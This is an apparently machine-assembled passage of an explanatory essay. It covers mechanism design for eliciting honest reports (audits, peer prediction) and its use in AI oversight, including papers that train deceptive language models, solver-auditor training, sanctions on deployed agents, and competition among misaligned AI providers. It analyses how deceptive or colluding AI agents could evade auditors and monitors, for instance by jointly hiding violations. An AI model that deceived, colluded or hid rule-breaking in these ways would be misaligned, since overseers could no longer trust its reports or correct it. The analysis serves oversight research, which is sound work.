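A principal that can adjust its audits to the reports can also use a more extreme threat. It chooses the pattern of reports it wants and announces that it will respond to any other pattern by auditing either everyone or nobody. If it would audit everyone, liars prefer to be honest, and if it would audit nobody, low types prefer to lie, so the unwanted pattern is not an equilibrium. The difficulty, similar to that of an integer game, is that the principal might swing between auditing everyone and auditing nobody if agents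 took time to adjust. The results also assume a very large population and error-free audits.

### Recommending an equilibrium instead

A designer might reasonably prefer to keep the rules simple, recommend the good equilibrium and expect the players to follow. If each player expects the others to follow the recommendation, none gains by deviating, and the recommended equilibrium may become a focal point. Maskin and Sjostrom note that even the labels on strategies affect behaviour in experiments. They suggest that how the designer explains a mechanism, for instance by pointing out that a strategy is dominated, may be an important part of its design.

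How much confidence this requires depends on the cost of caution. Suppose the designer gets b if the players follow the recommendation and w if they end up in the worst equilibrium, while a cautious design guarantees c. Recommending is better on average if the probability that players follow is above

(c − w) ÷ (b − w).

In the audit example with a rate of 25%, the threshold is (1.87 − 0.25) ÷ (1.875 − 0.25), or about 99.7%. Relying on a recommendation would be foolish there, because one more percentage point of auditing makes it unnecessary. Suppose instead that in the checking game, the only way to remove joint skimming is to pay for outside verification, which reduces the total from 8 to 7. The threshold is then (7 − 6) ÷ (8 − 6) = 50%, and a recommendation may well be the better choice. With only two agents and no payments, insisting on full implementation could leave the designer with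 a dictatorship, which is a large sacrifice to make for certainty.

Whether players follow a recommendation depends on their interests as well as their beliefs. In the original checking game, the recommended equilibrium is also the best one for both reviewers, so each only needs enough confidence that the other will follow it. When joint skimming gives each reviewer a payoff of 5, following a recommendation to check means giving up an equilibrium they both prefer. If they can communicate, they may agree to ignore the recommendation. Designing for the worst equilibrium is safer in such cases, because the players would choose the equilibrium that the designer wants to avoid.

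A designer may also be justified in excluding only some bad equilibria. Ghosh and Hummel (2018), in *Implementing Optimal Outcomes in Social Computing*, study online forums that give the best answer a larger reward than the rest. When users choose only whether to contribute, the site can set the two rewards so that the only symmetric equilibrium, in which all users follow the same strategy, is the best outcome for the site. But there are also worse equilibria in which users follow different strategies. Copies of one model that have identical instructions and no way to tell themselves apart could not easily reach one of these, so the symmetric result may be enough for them. It would protect less well against bad outcomes among agents from several developers, because those agents may behave differently from the start and continue to do so.

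## Getting honest reports when nobody can check the answer

An audit needs someone who can find out the truth. For many tasks nobody can, or there are too few such people to check every report, as when students grade each other's essays in a very large online course. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for these cases. A designer who has no answer key pays each rater, human or AI, by comparing that rater's report with the reports of others.

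### Paying for agreement

Suppose half of all items are good and half are bad. Two raters examine the same item, and each sees the correct label 80% of the time, independently given the label. The designer pays each rater 1 if their reports match and nothing if they differ.

Whichever label a rater sees, an honest partner reports the same one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, because their labels match when both are right or both are wrong. An honest report therefore has an expected payoff of 0.68 and a false one 0.32, so honesty is an equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for both raters to always say "good" without looking, which gives each a payoff of 1. In that equilibrium, the integrity gap is as large as it can be and the reports contain no information.

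Paying raters for agreement can also fail to make honesty an equilibrium. If 90% of items are good, a rater who sees "bad" should still expect an honest partner to say "good" 62% of the time. The rater therefore does better by saying "good", which hides the faults the designer most wants to hear about.

### Scoring a report as a forecast

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser solved the rare-label problem in 2005. In their mechanism, the designer knows how the raters' observations are related and uses this to turn each report into a forecast of the partner's report. The designer then pays the rater by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by giving its true probabilities. When 90% of items are good, a report of "bad" becomes a 62% forecast that the partner will say "good", and a report of "good" becomes a 78% forecast. A rater who saw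 "bad" believes the 62% forecast, so it expects to earn more by reporting "bad". According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), this was the first mechanism to make truth-telling a strict equilibrium without verification.

The guarantee does not cover the other equilibria. If the labels are again equally likely and the payment is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast, a rater who says "good" earns 1 − 0.32² ≈ 0.90 when the partner also says "good" and 1 − 0.68² ≈ 0.54 otherwise. Honest raters average 0.78, but if both always say "good", each gets 0.90.

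Choosing a different scoring rule would not help. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 result by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings for two raters, two labels and a single task. If payments depend only on the reported labels and honesty is an equilibrium, some uninformative equilibrium pays more. The argument is simple when honesty is a strict equilibrium and the raters' observations are positively correlated. Saying "good" must then pay more than saying "bad" when the partner says "good", and saying "bad" must pay more when the partner says "bad". So it is an equilibrium for both raters to always say "good", and another for both to always say "bad". Each mismatch also pays less than one of the two matches, and therefore less than the higher-paying match. Since honest raters sometimes mismatch, they earn less on average than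 if both always gave the label with the higher-paying match.

Later designers asked raters for more information. According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), a designer who doesn't know in advance how observations are related can ask the raters about it or give each rater several tasks. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each rater for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Honesty is the equilibrium that pays raters the most, but *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) points out that this guarantee requires a very large number of raters for each item. A later version works for small groups, but it pays the maximum possible amount to raters who all give the same constant answer.

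### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh use several tasks to distinguish raters who agree because they examined the items from raters who agree without looking. A rater earns 1 point if its report on a shared item matches its partner's, and loses 1 point if its report on a second item matches the partner's report on a third. Reports on different items should match only by chance, so the penalty offsets the reward for agreement the raters would have reached without looking.

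In the original example, honest raters match on the shared item with probability 0.68 and across different items with probability 0.5, so they earn the difference, 0.18. Raters who always say "good" match every time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

| Payment rule | Both honest | Both always say "good" | Both toss coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.68 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Scored forecast | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
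| Agreement minus cross-task agreement | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The subtraction also keeps honesty the better choice when a label is rare. When 90% of items are good, a rater who sees "bad" and reports it has a 38% chance of matching an honest partner on the same item, compared with 26% on an unrelated item. Reporting "bad" therefore gains 0.12 on average, while reporting "good" loses 0.12.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that full effort and honesty together form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more. This holds even if raters differ in skill, randomize or treat each task differently, though the designer may have to multiply all the payments by a constant to make effort worthwhile. But other equilibria remain. Against a partner who always says "good", every strategy earns zero on average, so a rater has no reason to make an effort. If both raters swap the two labels, they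 earn 0.18, the same as honest raters.

The rule can fail when there are more than two labels, because labels that nearly match can also be evidence of honest work. Suppose raters grade essays as low, middle or high. For each pair of grades, the table uses invented numbers to show the probability that two honest raters give that pair to the same essay, minus the probability that they give it to two unrelated essays. Shnayder and colleagues call a table of these differences the Delta matrix.

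| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 0.14 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| **Middle** | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| **High** | −0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

If only exact matches count, honest raters earn an average of 0.22, the sum of the diagonal. But reporting "middle" essays as "high" adds 0.03 to a rater's average, compared with 0.02 for reporting them honestly, so honesty is not an equilibrium. Exact matching is safe when seeing one grade makes the partner less likely to have seen each of the others. Shnayder and colleagues found that grades on a large online-course platform did not meet this condition.

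Their correlated agreement mechanism counts any positively correlated pair as a match, so "middle" and "high" now match. Honest raters earn 0.28, the sum of the positive entries. No strategy can earn more, because honest reporting counts every positive entry and no negative ones. A rater who ignores the essays earns zero, since each row and column adds to zero.

Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness, meaning that no strategies pay more than honesty, and honesty pays strictly more than any strategy that ignores the item. It is slightly weaker than the two-label rule's guarantee, under which only a relabelling can tie with honesty. In the essay example, raters who report every "middle" as "high" also earn 0.28, so the designer may lose the distinction between the two. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that honesty is strictly better if no two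 rows of the matrix have the same pattern of signs and no two columns do. The essay example doesn't meet this condition because its "middle" and "high" rows have the same pattern. The designer also has to know the signs, but can estimate them from the reports if there are enough tasks.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium should help if raters look for the equilibrium that pays most. Experiments with people have produced mixed evidence on how much this matters. Some found honest reporting under peer prediction, but in a 2014 experiment participants coordinated on uninformative reports. Shnayder and colleagues also cite simulations in which honesty was much more stable under rules that paid it the most.

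But honesty may not be the highest-paying equilibrium if raters can coordinate on something easier to observe. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who glance at an essay's length or formatting instead of reading it. Suppose that length is unrelated to quality, and both raters say "good" whenever an essay is longer than the median. Their reports always match on the same essay and match half the time on different essays, so the cross-task rule pays them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.18 for honest work. A rater who reads the essays while its partner judges them by length earns nothing.

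Gao and colleagues proved that this problem affects every mechanism that pays raters based only on their reports and is designed without knowing how their observations are distributed. If careful observation takes effort, there is always some setting in which every rater prefers a different equilibrium to the honest one. The proof uses a signal that raters can see without effort and that has the same statistical pattern as their careful observations. The mechanism must pay the same for reports of either, so raters who use the effortless signal earn as much for less work. A designer who knew the exact distribution might avoid this in some cases, but designers rarely know it.

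Their remedy is to check some reports against a trusted evaluation and pay a flat amount for the rest. Suppose the trusted evaluation is always right, and the designer applies the cross-task rule to it. A checked rater earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 by being honest and nothing by reporting length. If reading an essay costs the rater 0.06, honesty is the better choice when the designer checks more than 20% of reports. Since no rater's pay depends on another's report, honesty is then a dominant strategy and the only equilibrium, so the designer gets full implementation.

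Using peer prediction for the unchecked reports is worse than paying a flat amount for them. If the designer combines checks on a share p of reports with peer prediction on the rest, raters who report length earn 0.5(1 − p), and honest raters earn 0.3p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.06. Honesty is the better-paid equilibrium only if p is above 61%, and reporting length remains an equilibrium until p reaches 70%. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, flat pay needs checks on only 2% of reports, while the combination still needs checks on 53% for honest raters to earn more. Gao and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, flat pay needs no more checks than the combination for all the peer-prediction rules they knew of that work without knowledge of the distribution.

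Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed. Part of the disagreement is that Gao and colleagues treat rewards as free to the designer, which is reasonable for course grades or points but not for wages. They also report that a flat-pay system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class. A more basic limit is that somebody must be able to evaluate the items chosen for checking. If raters can tell which questions are too hard for any trusted evaluator, checks on the easier questions give them no reason to be honest about the hard ones.

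### A small chance of an honest partner

A designer might also try to eliminate the bad equilibria by adding a few raters who are honest whatever they are paid. Dasgupta and Ghosh claim that if each task has some chance, however small, of getting a trusted rater who is right more than half the time, then full effort with honest reporting is "essentially the only equilibrium", even if the mechanism cannot tell which raters are trusted.

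In the two-label example, using trusted raters works against raters who always say "good". Without trusted raters, a lone rater who becomes honest still earns zero. With a 1% chance of an honest partner, that rater gains 0.18 × 0.01 = 0.0018. This is enough if looking takes no effort. Otherwise, the designer has to scale up the payments by a factor a hundred times larger than when all partners are honest. Raters who swap the labels are harder to stop. With a 1% chance of an honest partner, a rater who swaps still earns about 0.176 and one who is honest loses the same amount, so swapping has to be treated as an exception to the claim.

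When raters are rewarded only for agreeing, a 1% chance of an honest partner is too small to matter, as in the checking game. If the partner otherwise always says "good", a rater who sees "bad" still has a 99.3% chance of matching by saying "good".

The 2025 paper *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* contains the stronger lemma mentioned earlier, that if there is any chance an observer is unconditionally honest, the truthful equilibrium is the only one. The mechanism is more complicated than the cross-task rule. A "source" knows something the designer wants to learn, such as the location of a device, and observers receive signals that the source can distort. For example, the device can delay its replies to seem further away. The observers report their signals, predict each other's, and say what they think the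 source knows.

The lemma depends on several assumptions:

- The source is identifiable, meaning that no pattern of signals is possible under two different truths.
- Each signal an observer might receive leads it to different beliefs about the others' signals.
- The participants are rational and risk-neutral, and they know the model.
- They do not collude. The same paper shows that collusion-resistant mechanisms generally do not exist in this setting.

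Even with these assumptions, the proof has a gap. To rule out an equilibrium, one has to show that somebody gains by changing strategy alone. The proof's argument is that a dishonest observer earns less when paired with the honest one, and otherwise earns less than it would in the truthful equilibrium. Comparing equilibria this way would also wrongly rule out joint skimming as an equilibrium of the checking game, because joint checking has a payoff of 4 instead of 3.

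The lemma looks too strong as stated, because one part of the payment seems to allow a counterexample. Each observer gets a bonus of 1 if all observers name the same value for the source's information. Suppose there are at least three observers, one of whom might be unconditionally honest, and everyone else names the same false value but is honest in other ways. An observer who switches to the true value still disagrees with at least one other, and so loses any chance of the bonus. The source cannot gain by naming the true value alone either. The idea behind the lemma does work against equilibria in which raters are nearly indifferent.

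### A conforming equilibrium that pays less

*A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (2026) makes the more modest claim that it can be an equilibrium for every agent to conform, which means reporting its own observation. Agents vote on a yes-or-no question. The majority splits a reward and the minority splits a penalty. Instead of conforming, an agent can skip the work and report whichever answer was more likely beforehand. The designer tunes the ratio of the reward to the penalty so that conforming earns more and makes up for the effort it takes.

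Sometimes no ratio meets the paper's conditions. This happens, for example, with 11 agents, 5 of whom do not conform, when the answers are equally likely and observations are wrong 45% of the time. The paper also acknowledges that, even when everyone conforming is an equilibrium, informative observations alone do not ensure that payoffs rule out the case in which nobody conforms. Its analysis assumes that a majority conforms.

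In a three-agent example, let the reward and penalty both be 3, the two answers be equally likely, and each observation be right 80% of the time. If everyone conforms, the vote is split with probability 0.48, so each agent averages (3 − 0.48 × 3)/3 = 0.52 before subtracting effort. An agent who stops conforming alone averages −0.20, so conforming is an equilibrium if the effort is small enough. If nobody conforms, all three give the same answer, nobody is penalized and each gets 1. An agent who conforms alone then averages −1. Both profiles are strict equilibria, and all three agents prefer the one that gives the designer no information. The mechanism has nothing like the subtraction that makes blind agreement worthless in the cross-task rule.

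### Peer prediction with language models

Language models can score reports as well as provide them. *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024) proposes asking agents for reports in ordinary language and paying them according to how consistent a language model finds the whole set. If the model can detect a lone false report among honest ones, honesty is an equilibrium. The proof does not cover the case where agents all tell the same coherent lie, which might look as consistent as the truth.

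Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on models with up to 405 billion parameters. Several "participant" models answer the same question. An "expert", which can be a much weaker model, estimates how likely participant t's answer is, both before and after reading participant s's answer. Participant s then scores

log Pr(t's answer | s's answer) − log Pr(t's answer).

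An answer that doubles the probability scores log 2, or about 0.69. The expert, rather than the designer, supplies the knowledge of how answers are related, so the method works with long written answers as well as labels.

Qiu and colleagues state that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no equilibrium gives any of them a higher score. If beliefs differ, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts. But the claim that no equilibrium scores higher treats the experts as players who adjust their forecasts, and the experiments did not train the experts on their scores. Without that adjustment, raters could score higher by always giving the same label. In the two-label example, suppose the expert's forecasts are always based on honest raters. It gives "good" a probability of 50% at first and 68% after reading another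 "good". Honest raters then average about 0.07, while raters who always say "good" get log(0.68/0.5), or about 0.31. An expert that learned to predict these reports would give "good" a probability of 100% both times, and the raters' score would fall to zero.

For the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and withheld the correct answers from the scoring. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The scores came from a pool of four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive, and an expert with only 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

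Peer prediction was also better at telling honest participants from deceptive ones when the expert was much weaker than they were. Direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on participants' answers because it cannot work out the answer itself, so a misleading answer makes its forecasts worse.

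The results varied a lot between models and subjects. When one copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was honest and another was deceptive, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, but on only 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert. The correlation between average score and accuracy across topics was 0.80 within mathematics, 0.02 within the humanities and −0.56 within general knowledge. A developer would therefore need some questions with known answers to find out where the method works. If a capable and trustworthy judge is available, direct judging may be the better choice, because a 7-billion-parameter judge predicted correct answers better than peer prediction did with an expert of any size tested.

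The theorems cover a model that deceives alone, so Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceivers in a pool of four. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the expert, honest participants scored higher when there was one deceiver, but deceptive participants scored higher when there were two or three. With a much smaller expert, of 360 million parameters, honest participants still scored higher when there were two deceivers, and the results were mixed when there were three.

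Comparing the scores of honest and deceptive participants shows whether liars can be identified, but not whether they would gain by becoming honest. Qiu and colleagues tested this by comparing each participant's score with what it would have earned by switching between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same. With the smaller expert, honesty earned a higher score overall, even when three of the four participants were deceptive. This is encouraging evidence that the scoring discourages the deception they tested, but the deceptive participants were following prompts rather than searching together for the highest-scoring answers.

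## AI training, oversight and deployment schemes that rely on an equilibrium

Peer prediction rewards models based on how their reports agree with other reports. Other proposals apply equilibrium reasoning more broadly, such as to training a model alongside its auditor, punishing agents that break rules, or relying on competition between AI companies. In each case, the reason to expect good behaviour is that it is part of an equilibrium. That reason is much stronger if good behaviour is proved for every equilibrium, but it still depends on the agents reaching one.

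### Training a solver alongside its auditor

Gary Becker's economic theory of crime (1968) treats an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to two models. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to send each answer for a more expensive check. A misaligned answer might be persuasive but wrong. "Incentive" here only means that training makes a behaviour more likely, so the models need not think about rewards.

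The solver gets r_A if its answer is aligned or nobody audits it, and r_M if an audit finds it misaligned. The solver also gets a bonus Ω for any misaligned answer, which represents the incentive earlier training created for such answers. The auditor gets r_catch for catching a misaligned answer. It loses r_audit for every audit, and a further r_fp if the answer was aligned.

Let p be the probability that the solver's answer is aligned and q the probability of an audit. The solver's gain from aligned answers is

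q(r_A − r_M) − Ω,

and the auditor's gain from auditing is

r_catch − r_audit − p(r_catch + r_fp).

In a mixed equilibrium both gains are zero, so

p = (r_catch − r_audit) ÷ (r_catch + r_fp) and q = Ω ÷ (r_A − r_M).

This is the only equilibrium if Ω is positive but smaller than r_A − r_M, and if auditing raises the auditor's payoff when it catches a misaligned answer and lowers it when the answer is aligned. No pure equilibrium exists, because the auditor would stop auditing a solver that was always aligned, and the solver would then have no reason to stay aligned.

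A designer therefore has no equilibrium selection problem, but the equilibrium changes with the rewards in a surprising way. Suppose r_A = 1, r_M = −1, Ω = 0.5, r_catch = 1, r_audit = 0.1 and r_fp = 0.5. The table shows the effect of changing one reward at a time.

| Rewards | Aligned answers | Answers audited | Misaligned answers that escape audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60% | 25% | 30% |
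| Harsher penalty for the solver (r_M = −3) | 60% | 12.5% | 35% |
| Larger reward for a catch (r_catch = 4) | 87% | 25% | 10% |

A harsher penalty doesn't improve the solver's answers in equilibrium, because the auditor responds by auditing less often. As a result, more bad answers get through. To get better answers, the designer has to give the auditor a stronger reason to look for bad ones.

The models may also never settle at this equilibrium. If the auditor checks more than 25% of answers, training makes the solver more aligned. The auditor then has less to catch and audits less, so the solver becomes less aligned again. In this simple model, if both players adjust at the same time in proportion to their gains, they circle the equilibrium and slowly move away from it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium is generally not a stable attractor. Their preferred outcome,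 a solver that is always aligned and never needs an audit, isn't an equilibrium when Ω is positive. They therefore propose changing the rewards throughout training to keep the models close to that outcome without letting them settle.

Choosing the rewards is a bandit problem, in which the controller has to learn which of eight sets of rewards works best by trying them. It picks a set, trains the solver with the auditor fixed, then trains the auditor with the solver fixed, and scores the pair on separate problems. A correct answer that the auditor accepts scores 1, a caught error 0.5, a refusal to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an uncaught error −1. The controller keeps an average score for each set, giving less weight to older results. Before each choice it adds random noise to these averages, with more noise for sets it has rarely tried lately, and picks the highest. Standard bandit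 algorithms can guarantee results close to those of the best single option, but that guarantee doesn't carry over directly here because the value of an option depends on the training that came before it.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on programming problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as both solver and auditor. The solver writes code or declines, and the auditor can write one test intended to expose a bug. The reported hallucination rate is the share of all samples that are wrong solutions. Under the adaptive rewards, this rate fell from 61.9% to 28.6% on the validation problems. The best of the three main baselines ended at 59.8%, so the final rate under adaptive rewards was 52% lower in relative terms. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of 400 tasks, the rate was 56.75%, compared with 84% for a pair trained on a fixed reward for correctness, a reported relative reduction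 of 32%.

Some of the solver's improvement on LiveCodeBench came from declining tasks more often. It was more reliable when it attempted a task, but it solved fewer tasks than the solver trained on the fixed reward. It also scored worse than the original model on the values listed above. Each method had only one training run, so chance could explain part of the differences.

The experiment doesn't show whether the controller stabilizes good behaviour or just finds better rewards. One commenter suggested testing this by fixing the rewards once the solver performs well, then continuing training to see whether performance falls. One baseline kept a reasonable set of rewards fixed from the start, and its score stayed negative throughout. That run therefore doesn't show what would happen to a solver that was already good.

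The analysis also assumes that the solver and auditor do not collude. With the first set of rewards in the table, the solver's expected payoff in equilibrium is 1 and the auditor's is 0. If the solver always gave misaligned answers and the auditor never audited, the solver would get 1.5 and the auditor would still get 0. The auditor could then gain by auditing, so this isn't a Nash equilibrium. But if training rewarded two copies of one model for their combined score, colluding in this way would give them the highest score available. The controller sets both players' rewards together, which helps only if the available rewards make collusion unattractive.

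### Sanctions for breaking the rules

Deterrence can also continue after training. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing groups of deployed agents through a public "governance graph". Its nodes are an agent's possible standings, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and its edges are the permitted moves between them. One program compares the agents' actions and messages with published rules, and another imposes sanctions. The system doesn't need access to the agents' internal workings, so it can apply the same rules to agents from different developers.

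Each agent is a player whose payoff is its original payoff minus any sanction. Let a° be the profile with the highest total payoff, and let Δ be the most any agent could gain, before sanctions, by departing from a° while the others stick to it. Pierucci and colleagues show that if the sanction S for departing is larger than Δ, then a° is an equilibrium. They also describe compliance as each agent's dominant strategy, but their proof doesn't establish this because it only covers the case where every other agent complies.

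To see why the difference matters, suppose two agents share a computer cluster, and each can either stay within its quota or exceed it. The table shows their payoffs under three levels of sanction.

| | No sanction | Sanction of 1.5 | Sanction of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| First complies, second violates | 0, 5 | 0, 3.5 | 0, 1 |
| Both violate | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | −1, −1 |
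| Pure equilibria | Both violate | Both comply, or both violate | Both comply |

Without a sanction, an agent gains 1 by violating when the other complies, so Δ = 1. A sanction of 1.5 exceeds this gain and makes joint compliance an equilibrium. But when the other agent violates, the gain from violating is 3 before the sanction, so joint violation remains an equilibrium too. With the sanction, an agent does better by complying only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will comply, as in the checking game.

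The smaller sanction can even do harm, because if the agents stay in the bad equilibrium, each gets 1.5 instead of 3. If the sanction is a fine, someone else receives the difference, but if it is a suspension that stops useful work, the value is lost.

To make compliance dominant, the sanction has to exceed the largest gain from violating against anything the others might do:

S > max over i, aᵢ and a₋ᵢ of [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a°ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)].

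In the example this means S > 3. Joint compliance is then the only equilibrium, so the guarantee covers every equilibrium. The two conditions are the same in Nash's Prisoner's Dilemma, where playing hard gains a player 9 whatever the other player does. They differ most in games that already have a good equilibrium. In the checking game, a reviewer loses 1 by leaving joint checking, so the condition in the proof holds even without a sanction, but joint skimming is still an equilibrium.

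Pierucci and colleagues compare their sanction to a Pigouvian charge, which makes someone pay for the harm they do to others. A charge exactly equal to the harm would not remove the bad equilibrium here either. Violating lowers a compliant partner's payoff by 4 and a violating partner's by 2. After paying the charge, a violator would get 1 whether its partner complies or violates. An agent whose partner violates would therefore still prefer violating to complying, which would give it 0.

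The calculation also assumes that the monitor catches every violation. If it catches only a fraction d of them, the expected sanction is dS, and the condition in the example becomes S > 3/d. Agents that violate together may help each other hide it. Suppose the monitor catches every lone violation but only a quarter of joint ones. A sanction of 4 then reduces each joint violator's expected payoff by 1, to 2, so joint violation is an equilibrium again. Removing that equilibrium would require a sanction above 12.

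Graduated penalties are harder to analyse. Pierucci and colleagues compare graphs with two, three and four standings and recommend no single design. With only two, active and suspended, the penalty may be too harsh for a small error and too mild for an agent that finds violations worthwhile despite suspension. More standings allow finer distinctions but are harder to calibrate. If a first violation brings only a warning, S is no longer a fixed number but depends on how much the agent loses by being watched more closely and risking heavier penalties later. If that loss were only 0.5 in the example, an agent would still gain by violating when the other complied, so the good equilibrium would disappear.

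### Delegating a question to several models

The sanctions above depend on published rules that separate good conduct from bad, but when the task is to answer a hard question, a principal may only be able to rank the answers it receives. *ALIGN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models this situation as a game between language models. Each agent generates several candidate answers and submits one to the principal, also a language model, which ranks the submissions. An agent's payoff is a score for its rank, from 1 for first place to −1 for last, multiplied by how often the submitted answer appeared among its own candidates. Over up to 20 rounds, the agents shift towards answers that have earned higher payoffs, without any change to the models' weights.

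The welfare measure counts only the principal's utility. Let U_max be the value to the principal of the best candidate that any agent has generated. Zhu and colleagues define prices of anarchy and stability both as ratios and as differences. In the additive versions,

price of anarchy = E[U_max] − the principal's lowest expected utility in any equilibrium,

price of stability = E[U_max] − the principal's highest expected utility in any equilibrium.

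The multiplicative versions divide E[U_max] by the equilibrium utility instead of subtracting. The additive price of anarchy measures how much worse the chosen answer might be than the best one available to the agents.

It can be a lot worse. Zhu and colleagues cite two lower bounds from a 2023 paper on delegation by Suho Shin, Keivan Rezaei and MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi. Suppose the agents are symmetric and the principal does not know how their answers are distributed. Then no mechanism can guarantee an additive price of anarchy below

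E[U_max − maxᵢ Uᵢ,min],

where Uᵢ,min is the value to the principal of agent i's worst candidate. For example, if one agent has answers worth 0.9 and 0.2 and another has answers worth 0.8 and 0.3, the difference is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The principal might do no better than the best of the agents' worst answers.

The other bound concerns the price of stability, so it applies even at the best equilibrium. If the principal's utility runs from 0 to L, in some cases the principal gets almost nothing in every equilibrium, even though an answer worth nearly L is available. This can happen when one agent is much stronger than the rest. Suppose the strong agent has answers worth 0.9 and 0.02 to the principal and prefers the second. If no rival has an answer worth more than 0.01, the strong agent can submit the worse answer and still win.

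Zhu and colleagues exclude such cases with three assumptions. Agents have similar abilities, their preferences are not negatively correlated with the principal's, and an agent never submits an answer if it has another that is at least as good for both itself and the principal and better for one of them. Under these assumptions, they state that for any mechanism with one agent, some mechanism with several agents is at least as good for the principal "at the Nash equilibrium of each mechanism". This wording leaves unclear what happens when a mechanism has more than one equilibrium.

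A further result says that the principal can expect the full E[U_max], but only in an approximate equilibrium, where an agent might still gain up to 2ε by changing its strategy. The bound on ε for N agents is

ε ≤ 1 − exp(−N²/(2(N − 1)²)).

With three agents, 2ε can be as large as 1.35, on a scale where utilities run from −1 to 1. With an unlimited number of agents, the bound falls only to about 0.79. The actual gain from departing may be much smaller, but the proof doesn't rule out agents having strong reasons to abandon the good outcome. It also covers only this approximate equilibrium, so there may be worse ones.

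Zhu and colleagues also claim that the agents' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Their proof replaces each agent's average payoff over the rounds with the payoff from playing the average strategies, but this step is not valid in general. In the checking game, for example, reviewers who check together in half the rounds and skim together in the rest have no regret. If each independently checks half the time, however, skimming has a higher payoff than checking, so the average strategies are not an equilibrium. In general, low regret leads only to coarse correlated equilibria, though this counterexample does not prove that the algorithm fails.

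In the experiments, three small models answered mathematics questions and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model acted as principal.

| Test | Best other method | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 33.0% | 34.8% |
| GSM8K | 62.8% | 64.3% |
| GSM-Hard | 24.1% | 24.6% |

The gains are small but consistent. They may arise simply because a principal that sees answers from several models has more to choose from, so they don't show that the agents reached an equilibrium. The assumption about preferences looks reasonable for these tasks, since the average correlation between the principal's utility and an agent's was positive for every model and test, ranging from 0.16 to 0.51. The correlation could be very different for an agent with a reason to mislead the principal.

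### Competition between misaligned providers

Competition can protect a user even when every provider has such a reason, as long as they are biased in different directions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's goal includes patients' health but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If the companies' gains and losses from the choice of drug cancel out, the average of the systems' goals is exactly the doctor's goal.

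The general condition is called approximate market alignment. Write u for the user's utility and Uᵢ for provider i's, each between 0 and 1. There must be weights wᵢ that are at least zero and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action the user might take in every state of the world. No single provider has to be close to the user's goals.

In the simplest version of the game, each provider commits to a way of conversing, much as a company fixes a model's weights before release. The user works out how useful each provider would be and deals only with the best one. Every provider cares about what the user finally does, even if the user chose a competitor. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium the user gets at least V − 2ε, where V is the utility the user could get from a perfectly aligned provider.

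The proof is easiest to follow when ε = 0. Suppose two drug companies' systems have equal weights, c is zero and V is 0.8. The user chooses company 1's system, which always recommends that company's drug and gives the user only 0.6. Company 1 gets 0.9 and company 2 gets 0.3, so their average is 0.6, which equals the user's utility. Now suppose the best possible advice would give each company 0.8. Company 2 could offer that advice, the user would switch to it, and company 2 would gain 0.5, so the original arrangement was not an equilibrium.

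The same argument works for any number of providers. If the user gets less than V, the weighted average of the providers' payoffs is lower than it would be under the best advice. At least one provider must then gain by offering that advice, which the user would choose. When market alignment is only approximate, the comparison can be wrong by ε on each side, which gives the 2ε.

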